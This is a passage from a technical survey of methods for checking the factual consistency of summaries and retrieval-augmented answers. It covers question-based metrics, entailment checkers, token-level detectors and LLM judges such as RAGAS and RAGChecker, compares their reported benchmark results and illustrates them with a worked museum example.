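Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be too vague. One summary correctly named Cambridgeshire as a place with heavy rain. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one answer in the summary, but the article mentioned several places, so a model answering from the article could reasonably reply "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". The metric would then mark Cambridgeshire as wrong.

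A question-based metric can reject a correct detail because its question is too specific or too general. Suppose an answer says, "The museum next to the central station closes at 16:00 on Sundays," and the time is correct. The question "When does the museum next to the central station close on Sundays?" could go unanswered because no passage mentions the station. The shorter question "When does the museum close?" could return the weekday time, 17:00.

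To test whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions about 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase, the writers produced the shortest clear question, the longest reasonable one and some in between. The researchers then replaced QAFactEval's automatic questions with these. The human-written questions located errors no better than the automatic ones at any of the three lengths.

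Performance improved when the researchers used the correct labels to pick the best question for each phrase. A suitable question often existed, but identifying it required knowing in advance where the errors were.

The metrics also generated no questions about some of the errors, since about 26% of the wrong words were verbs or other words outside names and noun phrases. The researchers excluded these words from the scoring, so the published results overstate how well the metrics perform.

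Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models instead. When a question repeats most of a sentence, the question and its answer together contain nearly the same information as the sentence. Checking them is close to asking directly whether the source supports the sentence, but it adds a step in which two answers may fail to match.

### Smaller questions

Another solution is to make each question too narrow to contain an inherited error. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) splits a text into question-answer pairs that each cover one relation between an event and a participant or circumstance, and replaces everything else with words such as "someone". A summary saying that a man died of measles produces "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". The source article confirmed the death but not its cause, so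 only the second pair is unsupported. The single claim "The man died of measles" would combine the supported and unsupported information.

In this method, a person or a model decides whether the source supports each question-answer pair as a whole, instead of answering the question from the source and comparing the answers. Three people labelled each of about 3,100 pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.67 and 0.78. Agreement among the people who highlighted wrong words in CLIFF was only 0.35.

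Cattan and colleagues also asked people which summary in each of 37 pairs was more consistent. The difference between the two summaries' shares of supported question-answer pairs correlated with these preferences at 0.73, compared with 0.20 for the older question-based metric Q². Some of that lead came from human labels, since the correlation fell to 0.54 when GPT-4o decided which question-answer pairs were supported. On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlations were 0.71 for the question-answer measure, 0.81 for Q² and 0.67 for a method that checks claims, but these differences mean little with so few biographies.

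### Yes/no questions for news summaries

Large language models can write and answer questions without special training, and they can follow instructions about what form the questions should take. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write three or four yes/no questions about each summary. The model tended to write only questions whose answer was "yes", so the prompt required at least one whose answer was "no". The model then answered the questions twice, first from the summary and then from the article, with "unknown" as a third option.

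This design removes the need to match differently worded answers. It also separates contradicted statements from unsupported ones. When the answer based on the summary is "yes", a "no" based on the article indicates a contradicted statement, and an "unknown" indicates an unsupported one.

The researchers compared this method with a claim-based check, in which the same model listed the facts in each summary and judged whether each fact was consistent with the article. They used about 6,400 short BBC articles, each with summaries from seven systems and one written by the article's author.

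| Summaries | Consistency by questions | Consistency by claims |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences copied from the article | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| BART | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The BBC's own | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The sentences in the first row were copied from the article, so they should score 1. The question-based check scored them 0.20 too low and the claim-based check 0.12 too low. These errors are much larger than the differences between most of the systems, so neither method can rank the systems reliably. Both methods gave the BBC's own summaries the lowest score, which is probably correct, since an earlier manual review found that 37% of them included information that wasn't in the article.

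Gilhuly and Shahzad had no human ratings of the summaries, so they tested each method by checking the summary against itself. The answers from the summary matched the model's answer key for 83 to 87% of the questions, and the model judged 87 to 94% of the claims to be true. They conclude that the claim-based check is more reliable. However, a model that called every claim true would score 100% on this test, while one that answered "yes" to every question would not. The copied sentences have a similar bias, so the evidence favoring the claim-based check is weaker than it looks.

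### LongSumEval

Nguyen and colleagues designed LongSumEval for documents such as scientific papers, government reports and patents. It measures completeness by writing 6 to 12 questions about the document and counting how many the summary answers. For consistency, it writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, each with an answer, then answers them again from the document. If sᵢ is the similarity between the two answers to question i, the score is

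Consistency = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ, counting only values above 0.6

Answers that match poorly therefore get no partial credit. For example, the 0.5 that QAGS gave for the London attacker's wrong first name would become 0.

The table shows Kendall's tau between the metrics and human consistency ratings. LongSumEval here uses a 32-billion-parameter model and compares answers by word overlap.

| Summaries of | QuestEval | LongSumEval |
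|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Scientific papers | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Government reports | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| Reddit posts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Patents | 0.00 | 0.80 |

LongSumEval did better on news and scientific papers, but on Reddit posts it had almost no advantage over the much smaller QuestEval. The result for patents was not statistically significant, probably because the comparison covered only six systems.

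On government reports, LongSumEval's consistency scores had no significant relation to the human ratings, whichever way it compared the answers. One likely reason is that the summaries were nearly three times as long as those of the scientific papers, but the metric still used at most ten questions for each, so it left more statements unchecked.

### Using the answers to revise a summary

A failed question can also be turned into an instruction for revising the summary. LongSumEval lists the questions that the summary left unanswered and prompts a model to add the missing information. For a factual error, it gives the model the question and the document's answer to use in correcting the summary. In the museum example, the instruction would give the Sunday closing time as 16:00.

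Among summaries that initially scored below 0.73 for consistency, revision raised the average from 0.58 to 0.86 for patents and from 0.54 to 0.69 for scientific papers. When Nguyen and colleagues revised all the summaries, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.88 for patents and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for scientific papers. They think that adding missing content introduced new errors, and advise revising only low-scoring summaries.

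Chance probably explains some of the larger gains. Some summaries score low because the metric made a mistake, and these would tend to score higher on a second measurement even without changes. The researchers also scored the revised summaries with the same metric that had guided the revisions, and did not ask people whether the summaries had improved. A fairer test would include a group of low-scoring summaries that the model did not revise, and have people rate both groups.

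### What stronger models have fixed

Stronger models have improved the answering step. QAGS's answering model made mistakes on 32.5% of the questions it answered from XSum articles. Three people checked 390 of LongSumEval's answers and found that 99% of those with any content were factually consistent and an eighth of the "no answer" replies were wrong, for an overall error rate of about 4%. The comparison is rough because the texts and questions were different, but the gap is large.

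Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, found that recent language models still generate questions that inherit unverified assumptions from the claims being checked. Given the claim that a Bollywood movie won an Oscar in 1928, a model may generate a question about which movie won, although the first Oscars were in 1929. Their method uses a model to rewrite this as a series of questions, starting with whether there was an Oscar in 1928.

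Rewriting the questions helped less than the paper suggests. Compared with using the original questions, it changed the balanced accuracy of the open-weight model QwQ-32B by 0 to +1 points on biomedical claims and by −1.8 to +0.5 points on claims from Wikipedia. OpenAI's o4-mini gained more, 1.3 to 3.5 points, on a sample of 300 biomedical claims.

Vague questions also remain a problem. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) describes a method that works without a source text by asking a model again about the facts in its own answer. In the paper's worked example, the model correctly says that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. The follow-up question is "When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup?", and the model replies "1978, 1986 and 2022". Both answers are right, but the initial check flags the year as an error.

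Language models can now generate questions about more than noun phrases, but the questions still miss some content. On a test set of Wikipedia sentences split into smaller claims, o4-mini's questions covered 89% of the claims, as judged by another model. In LongSumEval, people judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything important in the document.

### Whether the questions are worth asking

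A strong model can also judge a statement directly, without questions. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested eight existing methods that split a claim into smaller parts, mostly questions, and trained a new method by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded questions that the source could answer, that each covered only one point, and whose answers affected the verdict.

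The table gives balanced accuracy. The first column is the average over nine benchmarks from the same collections as the training data. The second column is for LLM-AggreFact, which pairs model-written statements with source documents and is closer to checking RAG answers. MiniCheck is a model that other researchers trained to check statements against documents.

| Method | Nine benchmarks | LLM-AggreFact |
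|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| Direct verdict after written reasoning | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| Eight existing splitting methods | 75.2–81.9% | 68.9–77.1% |
| Trained question writer | 86.3% | 77.0% |
| MiniCheck | 80.5% | 80.3% |

All eight existing methods did worse on average than asking directly for a verdict. With a trained question writer, the method did better on average than asking for a verdict across the nine benchmarks. On LLM-AggreFact, however, it did no better than asking the untrained model to reason before answering, and MiniCheck beat both. Unlike MiniCheck, the trained method produces a list of questions and answers that a person can inspect.

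Questions may help more when the system also has to find the evidence. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims into questions raised the verification score by 3.6% compared with using the whole claim. The questions also served as search queries, so some of the gain may come from better retrieval.

Direct judgement can also locate errors, at least to the nearest sentence. *FineSurE* (2024) had a language model judge each sentence of a summary. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4% and agreed with people more closely than question-based metrics did. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. The test covered 492 sentences and had only one annotator. A team that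 needs to find the exact phrase that is wrong would still have to split the sentence further.

Questions may be most useful as a checklist. Roy Dipta and Ferraro gave a model the claim, the source and a list of questions to consider, then asked for a single verdict. Adding the questions raised QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy by about 3 to 6 points with their two weaker prompts, but by 1 point or less with the best one. When they added a separate step that answered the questions first, as QAGS and its successors do, o4-mini's accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. A team that already has a good prompt for judging statements therefore has little to gain from adding questions, and should test any separate answering step before adopting it.

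## Checking consistency with entailment models

An entailment model compares two texts without using questions. It gives three probabilities: that the first text supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a RAG answer, an evaluator uses the source as the first text and the answer as the second.

The simplest way to check consistency with an entailment model is to give it the whole source and the whole answer at once. Early attempts did little better than guessing, mainly because the models were trained on pairs of single sentences. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model gave a 0.91 probability that an article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. On their SummaC benchmark of news summaries, a model used this way had a balanced accuracy of 61.3%.

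### How SummaC works

Their method, also called SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For each output sentence, it keeps the highest support score from any source sentence, then averages these:

Score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

Here E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i supports output sentence j, and N is the number of output sentences. In the example above, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The output sentence that scored 0.04 lacks support.

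For the museum answer, the scores might look like this:

| Source | Open Sundays 10:00 to 17:00 | Adults pay 12 euros | Children under 12 free | Next to the central station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding history | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Opening hours | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Prices | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| **Best support** | **0.10** | **0.96** | **0.95** | **0.04** |

The answer's score is (0.10 + 0.96 + 0.95 + 0.04)/4 = 0.51. Like the QAGS score, it doesn't distinguish the contradicted closing time from the unsupported station. The entailment model's probability of contradiction could separate them, but SummaC normally doesn't use it. Adding it changed balanced accuracy by at most a point. This is not surprising, since the benchmark labels both kinds of error "inconsistent", so telling them apart doesn't improve accuracy.

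A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a layer that uses the whole range of scores for each output sentence. The layer has only 50 weights, which Laban and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples. This version is the entailment metric that reached 74.4% in the benchmark's original results, compared with 72.1% for the simple version.

Splitting the texts into sentences helped some entailment models far more than others. The simple version rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentences with a model trained only on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. It scored 72.1% either way with a model also trained on a newer collection, VitaminC. Better training data can therefore remove much of the problem with whole documents, although scoring by sentence still helps locate errors.

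### Half-right sentences and scattered evidence

The museum answer's first sentence gives the right opening time and the wrong closing time, but the whole sentence gets one score, 0.10. A system that deleted low-scoring sentences would remove the correct opening time as well.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a real example. They used a program to split a summary into claims, but one claim still contained two facts: that a woman was arrested on March 26 and that she could face 15 years in prison. The source confirmed the possible sentence but not the arrest date. A language model checking the claim gave it a support probability of 0.00, and deleting it removed the correct half as well.

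Splitting sentences into single facts helps locate an error, but it doesn't reliably improve the verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and seven smaller checkers, accepting a sentence only if every fact in it passed. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points for the others. The extra checks made the process two to four times as expensive.

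SummaC can also reject a correct sentence if the evidence for it is spread over several source sentences. "The museum closes at 16:00 on Sundays and charges adults 12 euros" is consistent with the museum's passages, but no single source sentence supports all of it. Laban and colleagues tried comparing each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences at a time, which improved the trained version by half a point at most. When the evidence comes from different documents, as it often does in RAG, neighbouring sentences don't help, and the checker has to read the passages together.

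### Training a checker for the task

Another approach is to train a model on examples that resemble the task. Two years before SummaC, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). Their model, FactCC, compares one summary sentence with a whole article. Labelling enough real summaries would have cost too much, so they took sentences from news articles and used a program to add errors. The program swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed "not". In one sentence, the football coach Guy Luzon became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". For consistent examples, they used unchanged sentences and paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back.

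This produced 1,003,355 training examples. On 503 real summary sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 51.5% for the same base model trained on MNLI. But when Laban and colleagues tested it on the six sets in their benchmark, it averaged only 62.8%. The artificial errors probably covered too few of the mistakes that summarizers make. Kryściński and colleagues found that FactCC mostly missed violations of common sense, which are hard to produce with simple rules.

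AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on a much wider mixture of data. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) report in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that it used 4.7 million examples from seven tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrasing, text similarity, search and summarization. Training took five days on eight GPUs. AlignScore scores each output sentence against source chunks of about 350 tokens, which lets it combine evidence within a chunk, and then averages each sentence's best score.

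Some of that training data was wrong because AlignScore's developers had used a language model to generate answers that were meant to be incorrect, but many were correct. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed such examples and trained on about a tenth of the original amount. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random consistent text scores above a random inconsistent one. With the same base model, AUROC rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. A different base model, already trained on entailment, reached 86.0%, so cleaning the data accounted for only part of the improvement.

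MiniCheck's developers wanted training examples that a model could not get right by checking only one fact or one source sentence. They generated some of them in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which therefore supports the claim.
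4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that a fact has lost its support, the developers label the whole claim unsupported.

For the fact "Adults pay 12 euros on Sundays", the two sentences could be "Adults pay 12 euros on weekdays" and "Sunday prices are the same as weekday prices". If either is missing, the Sunday price is unknown. The developers made other examples from real documents by deleting one sentence at a time and having a model check which facts the remaining text still supported.

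The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult sentence pairs from an existing entailment collection. The table compares the resulting model with others on LLM-AggreFact. People labelled the claims in this dataset by hand, and it contains no deliberately inserted errors. The costs are for the whole test set of about 13,000 claims, at 2024 prices.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Cost | Balanced accuracy |
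|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 60 million | 371,000 | $0.85 | 67.9% |
| SummaC, trained version | 60 million | 381,000 | $0.85 | 62.1% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | $0.20 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 35,000 | $0.24 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | $107 | 75.3% |

MiniCheck was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Its size explains only part of its lead over AlignScore, since AlignScore's balanced accuracy rose to 72.7% after further training on just the 14,000 synthetic examples.

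The trained version of SummaC did worse than the simple version in this test, though it did better on news summaries. One possible reason is that this test used the same cut-off score for every dataset, whereas the SummaC benchmark allowed a different one for each. A RAG team without labelled data would also have to use a single cut-off.

MiniCheck scores a claim against each document separately and keeps the best result. It can therefore combine sentences within a document but not evidence from two documents, which is a limitation for RAG. An evaluator can join the documents into one text, but *MiniCheck* does not test claims whose evidence is spread across documents.

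### What has overtaken MiniCheck

MiniCheck kept up with large models for some time. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares it with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on 11 sets of claims. Each scored higher on five sets, and they tied on one. By November 2026, newer models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), they were Nimble (from Bespoke Labs), Clef (Cloudflare), d1-ultra (Liquid AI), Decider (Perplexity) and Jev (Type-Safe). Other newer checkers give more than a yes or no. For example, the 8-billion-parameter models described in *InFi-Check* (2026) also label the kind of error.

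A model with a good average score on a benchmark may do poorly on a new kind of text. *PremiseCheck* (2026) reports a test of two versions of MiniCheck on 6,466 peer-review comments, 308 of which contained factual errors about the paper under review. The two versions had AUROCs of 59.5% and 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Reviewers' comments mix opinions with facts and refer to a long paper, so they are quite unlike the claims MiniCheck was trained on.

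Further training can help, but how much depends on the test data. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 86.7% on test data from the same project. On two other financial test sets, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.6% and from 58.6% to 62.6%. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to what a team could expect on its own documents.

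### Marking the unsupported words

A checker that marks individual words can handle sentences that are only partly correct. In the museum answer, it should mark "17:00" and "next to the central station" and leave the rest unmarked.

Kryściński and colleagues built an early version of this, a variant of FactCC that highlighted the suspected error in a summary and the relevant part of the article. The highlights cut the average time people took to check a summary sentence from 225 seconds to 178. People also agreed with one another more often, though perhaps partly because they all saw the same highlights.

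In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a model to detect unsupported text in RAG answers. The model reads the passages, question and answer together, up to about 4,000 tokens, and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported. It marks neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 as a single span. The training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported words, so the detector learned from errors that language models had actually made.

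The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contained an error, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flagged. F1 combines them using the same formula as word-overlap F1. The last column shows how closely the characters marked by the detector matched those marked by people.

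| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 for whole answers | F1 for marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 65.9% | 75.0% | 70.2% | 64.4% |
| Describing a business from data | 90.5% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 60.0% |
| Summarizing news | 64.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 44.6% |
| All tasks | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% | 58.9% |

The detector's results on the business descriptions considerably raised its overall figure of 79.2%. On question answering, the task closest to ordinary RAG, a third of the answers it flagged were fine, and it missed a quarter of the faulty ones. It was also better at recognizing a faulty answer than at finding the exact words that were wrong.

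LettuceDetect still did better than a prompted language model on the same data. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an average F1 over the three tasks of 72.8% for LettuceDetect, compared with 61.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash judging whole answers and 65.7% for the same model checking claim by claim. On question answering, Gemini caught 97.5% of the faulty answers, but only 30.1% of the answers it flagged were faulty. RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average F1, at 78.0%.

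LettuceDetect had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned what counts as an error from RAGTruth's annotations. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that LettuceDetect's token-level AUROC was 95.6% on RAGTruth's questions, but only 61.0% and 69.0% on two other collections.

LettuceDetect's successors cover more kinds of text. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) describes two detectors that handle code and the output of software tools as well as documents. The smaller has 307 million parameters and labels tokens as LettuceDetect does, while the larger has 2 billion and generates a list of unsupported passages with the type of each error. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic, using artificial training errors from faulty answers written by a language model.

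In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) mark only names, numbers and noun phrases. Their program looks for each one in the passages, comparing spelling, meaning and numerical values. It repeats the search after small changes, such as removing the best-matching passage, to check whether the match was a coincidence. They then train a model to reproduce the marks. Such matching could easily miss the error in the museum's closing time, because the passage on opening hours contains "17:00".

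### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Some detectors use them to estimate whether the passages influenced an answer.

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, have an open-weight model process a finished answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without. For each token i, they subtract one set of activations from the other:

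Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with passages) − hᵢ(without passages)

Supported words are expected to show a clear, coherent change, and unsupported words a weaker one. A word may depend on the passages indirectly, through earlier words in the answer. CORTEX therefore also calculates how much of the change remains after subtracting the changes in the earlier words that the model attended to. A small classifier, trained on labelled errors, turns the results into a score for each token. A final step smooths these scores, because errors usually cover several neighbouring words.

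This method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so it also works for closed models. However, it could have trouble with facts the analysing model already knows, since adding a passage that says Berlin is the capital of Germany may change very little.

CORTEX, tested with three analysing models on RAGTruth's questions, reached an average precision of 0.55 to 0.59. The best of five other methods based on a model's internals or its word probabilities reached 0.42 to 0.46. Average precision is high if the tokens with the highest scores are errors. CORTEX also led on a second collection, HalluRAG, but the labels there were rougher because GPT-4o had judged whole sentences, and every word in a faulty sentence counted as an error.

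For whole answers, CORTEX had no clear advantage. It had the highest average precision in four of six comparisons, but in three of those its lead was less than 0.005. The tests left out LettuceDetect, which uses only the text. CORTEX's AUROC for single tokens on RAGTruth's questions was 92 to 94%, slightly below the 95.6% that *RAGognizer* reports for LettuceDetect. The two tests may have differed in details, but they give little reason to think activations are better than text for this task.

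Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, use the activations of the model that writes the answer. They average the activations for the answer's eight most distinctive tokens into one vector, a, and convert the passages into another, d. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between them:

D = √[(a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)]

The matrix Σ describes how the differences between such vectors normally vary, so an unusual kind of difference counts for more than a common one. An answer fails if D is above a cut-off. Setting up the method takes about 200 labelled examples.

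On medical questions, LatentAudit had an AUROC of 0.942 and added 0.77 milliseconds per answer, while a GPT-4o judge had an AUROC of 0.948 and took about 5.3 seconds. But the errors in this test were artificial. The researchers made half of the 2,000 examples faulty by replacing the passages with ones that contradicted the originals, and real errors are often subtler.

For a harder test, the researchers took questions that need two documents and removed one, so the answers had only part of their evidence. LatentAudit's AUROC for distinguishing these answers from fully supported ones was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with about 0.99 for contradicted answers. A RAG system would produce such cases when it retrieves only half of the evidence.

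### When to use a small checker

A small trained checker makes the most sense when there are many answers to check and they resemble its training data. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), MiniCheck correctly judged 83.1% of about 3,000 claims from biographies, and GPT-4o correctly judged 84.3%. For most purposes, that difference would not justify the cost of using a large model to check every claim.

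Speed matters if the check has to finish before the user sees the answer. LettuceDetect checks 30 to 60 answers per second, which is fast enough, while a judge that takes five seconds would cause a noticeable delay.

A team with medical or legal files can run a small checker on its own computers without sending the documents to an outside service. Large open-weight judges can also run locally, but they need much more hardware.

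A small checker also makes results easier to repeat. A team that keeps the model file and settings can score answers the same way next year, but a commercial judge may be changed or withdrawn by its provider. Training a new checker is less predictable. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained Llama 2 detectors of two sizes, five times each, and one run failed at each size. The successful runs averaged an F1 of 78.8% for the larger model and 74.8% for the smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

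Teams can also combine the two, using a small model first and sending uncertain claims to a large one. *GauntletScore* cites a test of this arrangement, Jev-as-a-Judge, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The arrangement cut costs with little effect on accuracy, but the savings depended on how many claims went to the large model, not on the small model's confidence. The two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, so a claim on which they disagree may be a better candidate for human review than one on which the small model is unsure. Finding these disagreements requires running both models, which adds to the cost.

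## Checking claims with a language model as judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another system's output. A team can change what it checks by editing the prompt instead of training a new model. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAGAS, a popular method in which the judge checks a RAG answer claim by claim.

### The RAGAS procedure

RAGAS scores factual consistency, which it calls faithfulness, in three steps:

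1. The judge receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short claims.
2. The judge receives the passages and all the claims. For each claim, it writes a brief explanation and then answers yes or no to whether the passages support it.
3. A program calculates the score:

Faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

None of these steps needs a reference answer, so RAGAS can score live questions as well as test questions. The same is true of its two other scores. For answer relevance, the judge reads only the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. The program compares the embedding of each one, qᵢ, with that of the real question, q:

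Answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ cos(q, qᵢ)

If the museum's generator had answered only "Adults pay 12 euros", the judge would probably write questions about prices. These would be less similar to the visitor's question about hours and prices, so the incomplete answer would get a lower score, regardless of whether it was true.

For context relevance, the judge copies out the sentences from the passages that could help answer the question:

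Context relevance = copied sentences / all sentences in the passages

If the founding history has four sentences and the passages on hours and prices have one each, context relevance is 2/6 = 0.33. With a ten-sentence history, it would be 2/12 = 0.17, although the visitor would be no worse off.

Answer relevance and context relevance scores are hard to interpret in practice. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, tested RAGAS on 715 questions about telecom standards. Even when the retriever had found the right passage, average answer relevance ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 depending on the embedding model, with the same generator and judge, and context relevance averaged only about 0.3. The faithfulness score matched the researchers' own reading better.

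Some later versions of RAGAS score retrieval differently. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for the programming language R that replaces context relevance with two scores. Context recall is the share of claims in a reference answer that the passages support. Context precision is higher when useful passages come earlier. At each useful passage, the program calculates the share of passages up to and including that one that were useful, then averages these shares. The museum's useful passages came second and third, so context precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58.

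Es and colleagues tested the original RAGAS scores on 50 questions about events from 2022 onwards. To test faithfulness, they had ChatGPT answer each question once from a Wikipedia page and once without it, and asked two people which answer was more faithful to the page. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer people chose in 95% of cases. Agreement was 72% when the model was asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and 54% when it was asked to pick the better answer. RAGAS agreed with people in 78% of cases on answer relevance and 70% on context relevance.

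The 95% comes from an easy test. The events happened after the model's training data ended, so an answer written without the page was likely to contain a lot of made-up information. The researchers also broke ties between the 0-to-10 scores at random, which put those scores at a disadvantage.

Rehman and colleagues ran a harder test, using 383 claims from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with two annotators on 90 to 93% of the claims, depending on the document. But the annotators considered nearly all the claims supported, and the judge seldom flagged the same unsupported claims as they did. On the policy brief, agreement was no better than expected by chance. This judge's average score may be reasonable, but an editor relying on its list of unsupported claims would check the wrong sentences.

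### How splitting changes the score

The museum answer shows how much the score depends on the first step. The judge may split its half-right first sentence or leave it whole:

| First sentence | Supported claims | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Split into opening time and closing time | Opening time, adult price, child price | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Left whole | Adult price, child price | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The answer, the passages and the standard of support are the same in both rows. If one team reports 0.60 and another 0.50, their systems may be equally good if their answers were split differently. Scores are comparable only if the same model split the answers with the same prompt. Roychowdhury and colleagues recorded the intermediate output of RAGAS and found that it sometimes split a simple statement into several and left a complex one partly unsplit.

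A judge may also accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports as a recurring error. In the museum example, the unsplit first sentence would then count as supported, and the score would be 3/4 = 0.75.

Very small claims can lose a necessary detail. If the judge shortened "closes at 17:00 on Sundays" to "closes at 17:00", the passage on opening hours would support the claim, because 17:00 is the usual closing time. The score would rise to 4/5 = 0.80.

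Splitting text this finely owes much to FActScore (2023), which divides a text such as a biography into "atomic facts" and checks each against outside evidence rather than the passages given to the writer. Later work has not found one best size for a claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which the splitting rule changed the results of checking, and finer splitting did not help consistently across checkers and text lengths. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a system called DyDecomp used reinforcement learning to learn how finely to split, and the best size depended on the model checking the claims.

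Splitting can also drop a claim, which then counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. If the judge left out the claim about the central station, the score in the museum example would rise from 0.60 to 0.75. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a check for missing claims that rejoins the claims and uses an entailment model to estimate whether they cover the original sentence.

A good model seems to make few outright mistakes when it splits a response into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 others made no sense on their own, for instance because they used "it" instead of a name. The model missed three claims. So the main difficulty is probably choosing how finely to split responses and doing so consistently.

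### Separate scores for the retriever and the generator

A faithfulness score of 0.60 does not show whether the retriever found the right passages. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses claims to score each part of the system separately. It needs a reference answer, which the judge also splits into claims.

Suppose the reference answer for the museum makes four claims: it opens at 10:00 on Sundays, it closes at 16:00, adults pay a given price, and children under 12 enter free. The generator's answer makes five. The table lists two overall RAGChecker scores, two for the retriever and six for the generator. Here, "right" means only that the reference answer supports the claim, and "wrong" means only that it does not.

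| Score | Definition | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the answer's claims that are right | 3/5 |
| Recall | Share of the reference claims that the answer contains | 3/4 |
| Retriever: claim recall | Share of the reference claims that the passages support | 4/4 |
| Retriever: context precision | Share of passages that support at least one reference claim | 2/3 |
| Generator: faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the passages support | 3/5 |
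| Generator: context utilization | Of the reference claims that the passages support, the share in the answer | 3/4 |
| Generator: relevant noise sensitivity | Share of the answer's claims that are wrong but come from a relevant passage | 0/5 |
| Generator: irrelevant noise sensitivity | Share of the answer's claims that are wrong but come from an irrelevant passage | 0/5 |
| Generator: hallucination | Share of the answer's claims that are wrong and have no support in any passage | 2/5 |
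| Generator: self-knowledge | Share of the answer's claims that are right but have no support in any passage | 0/5 |

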